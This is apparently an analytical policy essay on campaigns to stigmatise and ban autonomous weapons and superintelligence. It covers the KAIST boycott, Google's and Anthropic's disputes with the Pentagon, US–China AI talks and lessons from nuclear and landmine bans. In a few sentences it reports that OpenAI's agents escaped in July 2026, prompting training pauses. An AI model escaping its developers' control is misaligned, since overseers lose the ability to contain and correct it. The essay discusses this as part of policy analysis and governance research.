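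The campaign may not deserve credit for this change in the developers' language, even though Amodei's essay appeared nine days after Sanders announced his bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said much the same in January. The summer's escaped agents are a simpler explanation for the new urgency in September. The leading companies also had an interest in pacing, since a slowdown that everyone observed would spare them the expense of racing without losing their position.

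The companies' past promises give reason for doubt. Before they embraced pacing, three of them had promised to stop in certain circumstances. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made comparable commitments in 2025. Semafor reported that Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI did stop some training in August and September after its agents escaped, which shows that a company can pause when it sees a danger in its own systems. Neither case suggests that a company will stop because others disapprove.

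The promises all depend on rivals doing the same. Holdouts often make this excuse, but campaigners can use it too. If Amodei and Hassabis would slow down provided others did, a treaty with inspections would meet their condition, and refusing to support one would embarrass them. Britain faced similar embarrassment when it made reliability the test for its cluster munitions. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, so they will probably need governments to approve the arrangement, and campaigners could ask for limits in return.

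### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. The Standard reports that another order, 14409, rules out compulsory licensing. Trump dismissed calls for new rules in mid-September, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

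On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to maintain internal controls, employ an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It does not limit how powerful a system the companies may build or how fast they may build it. If it reassures voters, it could weaken the campaign for a ban, as the 1963 test treaty weakened protests against nuclear testing. Six days before the signing, Miotti, the head of ControlAI, had argued in Time that governments should not wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

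The talks between the United States and China matter more for any prohibition. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the September summit in Washington. Beijing's statement used a more modest name, the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, although Reuters reported that China said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The two sides were due to speak again by November, and they reached the understanding about people and military decisions in Shenzhen that month. Neither government has publicly proposed limits on training, chips or research.

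The dialogue still resembles the beginning of MIRI's plan. MIRI's researchers do not expect a full treaty at once, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and let each side see more of what the other is doing. An incident channel does a little of that. Both governments could usefully go further by telling each other about their largest training runs, which would reveal some commercial information but would not oblige anyone to stop training. If they refuse even this over the next year, MIRI's plan will look unworkable for now, and campaigners will have to rely on the middle powers, or on the customers, investors and employees of AI companies.

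## Pressure on AI companies, researchers and investors

The companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, need customers, investors and highly skilled staff. Campaigners can therefore try to make a company's work disreputable among these groups without waiting for a treaty. Researchers and employees have tried this several times since 2018, mostly over weapons.

### The boycott of KAIST

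In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and described AI arms as weapons that would find and destroy targets without human control.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott after KAIST failed to give him and other researchers the assurances they had asked for. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams et al., 2018), pledging not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

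The letter became public on 4 April, days before a round of CCW talks. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that Shin denied any such plans the next day and soon made the promise in almost the researchers' own words. The researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

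The research programme seems to have changed very little, although Walsh called the quick response a success. In February a Hanwha official had named four priorities, starting with an AI command system and software for unmanned submarines. According to the Taipei Times (2018), KAIST listed four subjects after the boycott began: command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and recognising and tracking objects. Recognising and tracking objects could help a weapon find its own targets.

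KAIST may have kept its promise since, but it has taken on more military work. In 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to help unmanned military vehicles navigate rough terrain and cope with jamming (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). By 2025 it also ran a centre on military swarms, in which the arms maker LIG Nex1 takes part, according to The Asia Business Daily. In October 2026 the South Korean defence ministry opened the first of five AI centres, and KAIST is to support another (The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026)).

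The boycotters had leverage because a university depends on its reputation among scholars. But they asked KAIST to rule out work it said it had never planned to do, so it could agree while giving up almost nothing.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting, and several resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. They also published principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

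Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the affair made Google wary of any defence work. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Meanwhile, the data company Palantir had taken over the work for the Pentagon, and the programme has since grown to $13 billion, according to Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026).

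In April 2026 about 600 Google employees protested again, this time against a deal to put the company's Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work, and argued that staff would otherwise have no way of knowing about harmful uses or stopping them (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Google confirmed the deal the next day. The deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web reported.

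The contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that got in the way of a lawful use. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

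Google's staff were in a weaker position than in 2018. The company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for them to organise. Layoffs had made them more cautious, and some did not know about the deal. Managers could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

Google still avoids some weapons work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It left quietly, which avoided a public quarrel with the Pentagon but also put no pressure on other companies to follow.

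### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI company to put its systems on the US government's classified networks. Its contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use".

Pentagon officials threatened to drop Anthropic and name it a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. They also threatened to force the company to remove its limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), noting that officials were calling Claude both a danger and a necessity.

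Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are not reliable enough for them and that proper safeguards do not yet exist. He offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. This is a weak basis for a stigma, because he did not say the weapons were wrong in principle, and his objection disappears if engineers solve the problem. Many of the Americans whom Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed dropped their opposition when they read that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes.

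The next day President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

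In Adler-Nissen's terms, the Pentagon was the stigmatizer. It gave Anthropic a label associated with hostile foreign suppliers, set it apart from its competitors and took away business. The Pentagon could do this to a company within a week, but the nuclear ban's supporters lack the power to do any of it to a nuclear-armed state.

### What the rivals did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it claimed to have the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

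But OpenAI accepted a contract that allows its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the Pentagon from letting the models independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood when the contract was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from American contract law that this is probably wrong. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes experts who found that nothing in the weapons wording "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon.

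OpenAI's stronger argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the company runs the models only in data centres, under its own safety controls. This arrangement probably does rule out using them in a drone that works without a radio link, but software in a data centre could still choose a target for a drone that stays connected.

Customers boycotted ChatGPT over the deal and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he said looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March the company announced new wording. The changes strengthened the limits on surveillance of Americans but did not change the clause on weapons. It seems customers can change a contract within days, at least on a subject that affects them personally.

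By May, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Nolan. Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies to refuse.

### The courts

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to win two cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first label as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

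On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the second covers manipulation by "any person", so the judges did not need to find hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The majority also accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

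The ruling could affect any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A company that wants to forbid a military use now risks losing more than the contract, because the Pentagon can make other defence contractors remove the company's products from their military work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

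On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than Amodei's two exceptions. Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". It had still used Claude this way during the war with Iran, after the talks collapsed, so it could not replace the model at once.

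Anthropic has kept its limits for nine months, longer than KAIST took to settle, and has lost far more by doing so. It was willing to give up the Pentagon as a customer over weapons, but in the same month that it refused the Pentagon, it weakened its promise to pause development if its models outgrew its safeguards, because it would not risk falling behind its competitors.

### Employees and superintelligence

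On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

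Unlike the Google petitions, this letter was hardly a protest against management. Chief executives signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not call for a stop or even a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They addressed their demand to Washington and gave up nothing by making it.

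The statement may still have helped in the way the Future of Life Institute hoped its own would, by showing worried employees how many colleagues agreed with them. The day after it came out, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he and Amodei publicly supported pacing AI development, but Washington has not publicly proposed any limits on it.

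A researcher who resigns usually gives up more than one who signs a statement. In September NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left before his shares in the company vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic went public two months later, so he may have given up a great deal of money. His warning is more believable because he had a strong financial reason to stay. His resignation may not slow the company's work, however, since Anthropic can hire someone else.

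### Investors

The investor exclusion closest to these cases came in 2008, when Norway's state pension fund excluded Hanwha, KAIST's partner. Walsh and colleagues give the reason as cluster munitions, an older weapon. The investors who joined the Stop Killer Robots statement in 2025 called for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A fund would find it harder to exclude AI companies than the arms makers that KBC and others excluded over nuclear weapons. A cluster bomb has one purpose, but a company can sell the same language model to an army and to a hospital. A fund that wanted to avoid every company that accepted the Pentagon's terms would have to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Google's parent company. These are among the largest companies on the stock market, so the fund would fall behind its rivals whenever those shares did well.

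Investors have shown little reluctance to finance frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day but lost about two thirds of that gain before trading opened the next morning. The Pentagon's label and the company's own warnings about the technology did not deter buyers.

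### Does pressure change what anyone builds?

So far pressure has mostly changed who does the work. Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven, and OpenAI and others replaced Anthropic after it refused to continue on the Pentagon's terms. KAIST renounced only work it said it had never intended to do. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest is harder to judge, because it may have removed a strong competitor.

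People who defend military contracts often argue that a company that gives way to protesters makes room for a less careful one. The events of 2026 support this argument up to a point. Anthropic wanted a firm limit on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI settled for one that depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Nolan, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

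A buyer needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. The buyer would still find a supplier about two times in three. In reality the companies watch each other, and each acceptance makes the next refusal look more pointless. The treatment of Anthropic also made refusing more dangerous.

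The argument is also convenient for the companies, because each can use what the others are about to do as an excuse. It leaves out the value of delay. Google stayed away from most weapons work for several years, and the Pentagon was still relying on Claude after deciding to stop using it. The argument also holds only if a careful company that stays can influence how the customer uses its product, and Google gave up most of that influence when it agreed that it could not veto lawful uses.

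Campaigners' better reply is that skilled researchers are much harder to replace than companies. If enough of them refused to do a kind of work for any employer, no competitor could take it over. If only 3,000 people have the skills to advance the most capable AI (near the low end of MIRI's estimate), the signatories of the July statement could be as many as 44 per cent of them. If 30,000 people do, the share is about 4 per cent. In either case the true share is lower, since some signatories surely do other jobs.

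A partial refusal would achieve much less. If a tenth of the researchers at every company left, and progress depended only on the number of researchers, a two-year project would take about twelve weeks longer. Losing the best researchers would cause a longer delay. But if they left only one company, its competitors would gain ground and might hire them. The people who stayed at that company would also, on average, be less worried about the risks than those who left.

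The KAIST boycott came closest to a refusal by a whole field. Its signatories worked in 30 countries, so KAIST could not simply turn to other researchers of the same standing. But they were refusing visits and joint projects, and none had to give up a salary. Nobody has organised anything comparable at the companies building frontier AI, where a walkout would also have to include Chinese researchers to slow the whole field.

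Researchers may not keep this leverage for long. The July statement begins from the companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research". If they are right, a company will soon need fewer people, and a walkout that would delay it by months today might hardly slow it in a few years.

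## Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear technology, but critics think the comparison misleads governments. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, policies modelled on nuclear controls raise false hopes of stopping AI models from spreading. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a Finnish briefing paper, defends the comparison but acknowledges that some experts call it an irrelevant distraction.

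That dispute is mostly about inspectors and export controls. Campaigners instead took from the nuclear ban the idea that a prohibition can make a technology disreputable even if its owners reject the prohibition. The table compares the features that affect whether this could work for AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
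| Visible victims | survivors of two bombings and of tests | thousands a year | almost none known when states agreed the ban | some in current wars, hard to attribute | none |
| Clear definition | yes | yes, with exceptions for similar devices | yes, by the weapon's purpose | disputed, because autonomy is a function | disputed, because it is a level of performance |
| Means of checking | inspectors and satellites | stockpile reports, remnants in the ground | no inspections, but injuries would show | very weak, because the difference lies in software | fair before training, weak afterwards |
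| Already exists in number | about 12,000 warheads | tens of millions | no, only prototypes and a first product in 1995 | yes, and growing | no |
| Value to holders | very high | moderate, usually replaceable | low | high and rising | possibly enormous, unproven |
| Number of holders | nine states | dozens of states | two or three states | many armies for air defence, few for attack | none yet; a few companies are trying |
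| Civilian uses | energy and medicine use the same science | none | many for lasers, none for blinding | many for the drones and software | almost every use of AI |
| Whom stigma can reach | allies, lenders and voters, mainly in democracies | governments that claim to be humane, manufacturers | officers and legislators | suppliers and allies, perhaps voters | researchers, customers, investors |

The nuclear ban has been hurt most by the fact that the countries with nuclear weapons want to keep them, and armies with autonomous weapons want to keep theirs too. Autonomous weapons also spread much more easily than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes a large industry that other countries can usually detect, while an army can put targeting software on a cheap drone.

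### Why some bans work

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) compared nine attempts to ban a weapon or a way of fighting, from crossbows to blinding lasers. She counted a ban as successful only if states enacted it and it limited the weapon's use. She argued that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians, is not very effective or has a substitute. It also helps if the rule is clear and narrow, if it builds on an earlier rule, if the public cares and if enough of the relevant states commit themselves. Of these eight traits, only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

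Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were very effective and hard to replace. In 1096 Pope Urban II forbade Christians to use crossbows against each other. But a crossbow let a peasant with little training kill a knight, and the ban failed almost immediately.

Building on work by the lawyers Crootof and Sean Watts, Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) separates whether states want a limit on a weapon from whether the limit could work. States weigh the weapon's military value against how horrible it is. A limit can work if it is clear, armies are able to obey it, rivals can check compliance, and only a few states have to agree. Most states have given up chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause much more suffering, but the nuclear powers have kept them because nothing else does the same job.

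This is discouraging for campaigners, who can publicise a weapon's horror but can do little about its value. Scharre and Lamberth also argue that in the heat of war, armies hold back because they fear reprisals, not because other countries disapprove. They point out that Nazi Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against powers that could answer in kind. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because it does not explain why the United States refrained from using gas in the Pacific war, which Price and Tannenwald credit partly to legal and moral opposition.

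Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew more hope from nuclear history. He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them, and that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. He also warned that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", so assurances of meaningful human control will be largely inadequate. "Normal accidents" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures in systems so complex and fast that small faults combine before the operators understand what is happening.

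Crootof agrees with Scharre and Lamberth that a weapon's military value matters most to a ban's success, that rules need clear lines, that earlier rules help later ones, and that a ban needs the weapon's main holders to take part. They seem to disagree about scope, because Crootof recommends narrow bans, while Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans last better than rules allowing some uses. The blinding laser protocol fits both views, since it covers very few weapons but forbids their use in all circumstances.

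The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons only partly satisfies them. Its outright bans could work like the laser protocol, but its rules for the remaining weapons would depend on circumstances, and such rules have a poor record in war. In 1930 and 1936 naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. A submarine that surfaced to give warning became an easy target, and it had no room for passengers. According to Crootof, every navy with submarines except Japan's broke the rule in the Second World War.

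A requirement that a person approve each target could fail for the same reason. An army that obeyed the rule would lose its drones wherever jamming cut the radio link, just as a navy that obeyed the older rule would have lost its submarines. Limits on where and for how long a drone may search would be easier to follow, because the commander can set them before launch.

### What outsiders can check

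Governments have had an unusual amount of practice at checking nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required it. Outside the nuclear field, it finds only two major agreements since 1945 that required monitoring, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned.

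The landmine and cluster munition treaties can work without inspectors partly because the weapons leave evidence in the ground. Biological weapons are easier to hide, and the 1972 convention against them has no inspectors either. The Soviet Union kept running a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the difficulties that AI treaties would face to those of the biological convention.

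Compliance may be even harder to verify for autonomous weapons. Crootof noted that reports conflicted on whether a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, could fire by itself. An army can also change a weapon's software after inspectors leave, so Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider devices that monitor the software continuously. But with such monitoring, a routine update just before a war could look like a breach and alarm the other side.

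One suggestion is to regulate features that outsiders can see. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Some Cold War treaties took this approach and limited whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because nobody could easily check which warhead a missile carried. But making a rule on autonomous weapons easier to check also means that armies have to give up more, because a ban on small armed drones would cover the remotely piloted ones on which both armies in Ukraine depend.

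The best time to check compliance with a ban on superintelligence is before anyone has built it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, but running it takes much less computing, and anyone with a copy can send it abroad as a file. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts this with moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders, which other countries notice fairly easily. Once a developer has openly released a model, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Nuclear inspectors can count warheads after a country has built them and check that it dismantles them, but inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence might be unable to do the same with copies of a model.

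### What later events did to the predictions

Crootof wrote in 2015 that a nuclear ban still seemed out of reach, but 122 states adopted one two years later. She also argued that a ban can hardly count as a success if the countries that make or use the weapon reject it, and so far she has been right about the nuclear ban's effect.

She also predicted that states would not agree to ban autonomous weapons, or would not obey the ban, unless its definition was too narrow to cover any they wanted. China's 2018 proposal and Britain's old definition of autonomy were both that narrow. The campaign has grown more than she might have expected. Five states called for a ban at the first CCW meeting in May 2014, and 130 now support a treaty. But Stop Killer Robots now asks for a mixture of bans and rules, which is closer to her recommendation than to the campaign's position in 2014.

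Regulation, which Crootof thought more realistic than a ban, has not gone well either. She favoured a general convention followed by detailed protocols, although she admitted that this might only postpone the hard questions. The CCW already works this way, and in November 2026 Russia still refused to accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The main opponents of a ban have also resisted binding regulation.

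Crootof recognized exceptions to the rule that states keep effective weapons, including landmines. In June 2014 the United States promised to stop making or buying the types banned by the Mine Ban Treaty, with the aim of joining it. American policy has since reversed several times, and five European countries have left the treaty because they feared Russia. Chemical weapons are her better exception. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks and protective suits, which slows them down, but few armies have used gas since 1945.

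In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth listed the landmine and cluster munition bans among those that had largely succeeded. They would have to be more cautious now, because governments have since abandoned the bans as the weapons became more valuable to them. But those withdrawals fit their theory that a ban's success depends partly on the weapon's military value.

The clarity of a rule has mattered less than either account suggests. CCW members accepted a definition of autonomous weapons in September 2026, but this did not lead them to negotiate a binding rule that November. If the lack of a clear definition had been the main obstacle, Russia should have had less to object to by then.

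Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in 2023 that rivals could not verify limits on AI in nuclear command systems. Presidents Biden and Xi nonetheless agreed the following year on human control over nuclear weapons. Their agreement supports Lamberth and Scharre's finding that informal agreements can succeed as often as treaties, but neither leader gave up anything he was known to want. Lamberth and Scharre also proposed an agreement on incidents between uncrewed vessels, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* supports the idea. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a modest step in that direction.

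The evidence on the expert communities Maas describes is mixed. The Red Cross committee's doctors and lawyers did preparatory work for the laser ban, and FIIA credits experts with supplying the knowledge behind nuclear safeguards. Letters from AI researchers against autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty, and the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies has not led Washington to propose limits. Experts seem to matter most when governments have some interest in an agreement and need help with its details. Many of the best-informed AI researchers also work for companies that an agreement would restrict.

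Maas's warning about accidents looks sound. Soldiers were supervising the Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003, so the batteries would have met a simple requirement for human involvement. OpenAI has far more technical expertise than most armies, yet its agents escaped in July 2026. If such failures continue, the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would prevent fewer accidents than it seems to promise.

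### One refusal out of five

Stigmatizing a weapon rarely persuades every country to give it up. By CSIS's count, at most about four fifths of the countries that once made anti-personnel mines had stopped. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the remaining holders can do.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that five holders of autonomous weapons each obey a ban with probability 0.9, independently of one another. If each would otherwise cause about the same harm, the ban reduces expected harm by roughly 90 per cent. An army that refuses still kills people, but its refusal does not undo the reduction in harm from the other four giving up their weapons.

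If the ban covers superintelligence, and one such system built anywhere is enough for disaster, then safety requires all five holders to comply. The chance of that is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The same level of compliance that makes the weapons treaty a great success leaves a 41 per cent chance that somebody builds the system. To raise the chance of safety to 90 per cent, each holder would need to be about 98 per cent likely to comply. With twenty holders, each 90 per cent likely to comply, the chance of safety would be only 12 per cent.

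Nuclear weapons fall somewhere between the two. If eight of the nine nuclear powers disarmed, a nuclear war would become much less likely, but the ninth could threaten everybody else, so none wants to disarm first. The nuclear analogy fits superintelligence best on this point, because a lone holdout gains more as others give up the technology. By contrast, an army that kept its landmines after everyone else had destroyed theirs would gain very little.

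Some people dispute that one superintelligence is enough for disaster. A company that broke the ban might fail, or its system might turn out to be controllable. If each refusal had only a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of safety would rise from 59 to about 86 per cent. Enforcement could also raise that chance by making cheating less likely to succeed, even if it made no one less willing to try.

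### Do refusals spread?

The assumption that the five holders decide independently is the least realistic part of the example. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, though domestic institutions make democracies somewhat slower to follow. Even a mistake can start such a cycle. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany then began the Blitz.

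If a single refusal always led the other four holders to refuse, expected compliance with the ban on autonomous weapons would fall from 90 to 59 per cent, because one refusal would end compliance by all five. Under the strict assumption about superintelligence, the chance of safety would stay at 59 per cent, since one refusal is already enough to cause disaster. Under the milder assumption, with a 30 per cent chance of disaster for each refusal, the chance of safety would fall from 86 to about 66 per cent.

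Refusals do not always spread so widely. Only five countries have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty, and Anthropic was the only AI company to hold out against the Pentagon's terms.

Compliance may spread too. Crootof describes a possible snowball effect, in which each state that supports a ban makes it easier for the next to do so. Uppsala University (2026) proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons without the largest powers in the hope of such an effect, arguing that standards "have a way of spreading". In 2008, several governments dropped their objections to the cluster munitions treaty soon after Britain did.

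The NPT offers the longest record. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, and names eight important countries that stayed out. France and China joined in the 1990s with nuclear weapons, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined that decade without them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have the bomb. The growing norm against proliferation probably made it easier for Argentina and Brazil to give up their nuclear ambitions, but the two rivals had also begun to inspect each other's facilities, and both had recently returned to civilian rule.

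Suppose, again for illustration, that the first of the five holders has a 90 per cent chance of complying and that each later one, seeing the earlier ones comply, has a 98 per cent chance. The chance that all five comply rises to about 83 per cent. If the five always acted alike, it would be 90 per cent. Fewer separate decisions would also help. If Washington and Beijing controlled all five companies and each government had a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that both complied would be 81 per cent.

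But the last company outside a ban on superintelligence would have the field to itself, so each company that complied would give the rest a stronger incentive to refuse. Compliance would spread only if disapproval of the holdouts grew faster than that incentive. No earlier campaign faced this difficulty to the same degree. The campaign to ban blinding lasers did not face it at all, because an army with the only such lasers in the world would not have won a war with them.

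### Where AI campaigners have an advantage

The nuclear ban asks governments to give up weapons that they credit with preventing invasion, whereas a ban on superintelligence would not take away anything a country already relies on for its defence. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies integrate it into their forces. They list successful early bans on blinding lasers, nuclear weapons on the seabed, and military bases in Antarctica or on the moon. According to *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020), governments usually lose influence over a technology once it becomes cheap and widely available.

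Most of the successful early bans covered things of little military value, however. In 1899, 24 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, which was an easy promise because balloons were poor bombers. Aeroplanes then made bombing from the air look useful, and when states tried to renew the ban in 1907, France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify the renewal. Nobody has built superintelligence, but companies and governments already expect it to be valuable, so a ban would have to overcome those expectations from the start.

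Autonomous weapons have largely lost this advantage, except for types that no army has yet fielded, such as large swarms that hunt people. A government could give those up without weakening its present defences.

The supply of advanced chips gives governments a second advantage, because only a few countries make the chips and the machines that print them. Governments could control chips much as they control enriched uranium. Lamberth and Scharre note that such restrictions could work even if a few chips got through, because a violator would need thousands.

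Chips are a less reliable bottleneck than uranium, though. Better engineering can reduce the amount of nuclear material a bomb needs only so far, but the computing needed to reach a given level on one standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, falling to about one four-thousandth of the original amount. China is also spending heavily on its own chip industry.

The American chip export controls of October 2022 were the first serious test. Lamberth and Scharre wrote that, if successful, they would effectively lock China out of the most advanced AI. The controls may have slowed China, but they did not lock it out. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than two years later. Because the United States imposed the controls against China's will, they are better evidence of how a ban might restrain a holdout than of what the two countries could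 achieve together.

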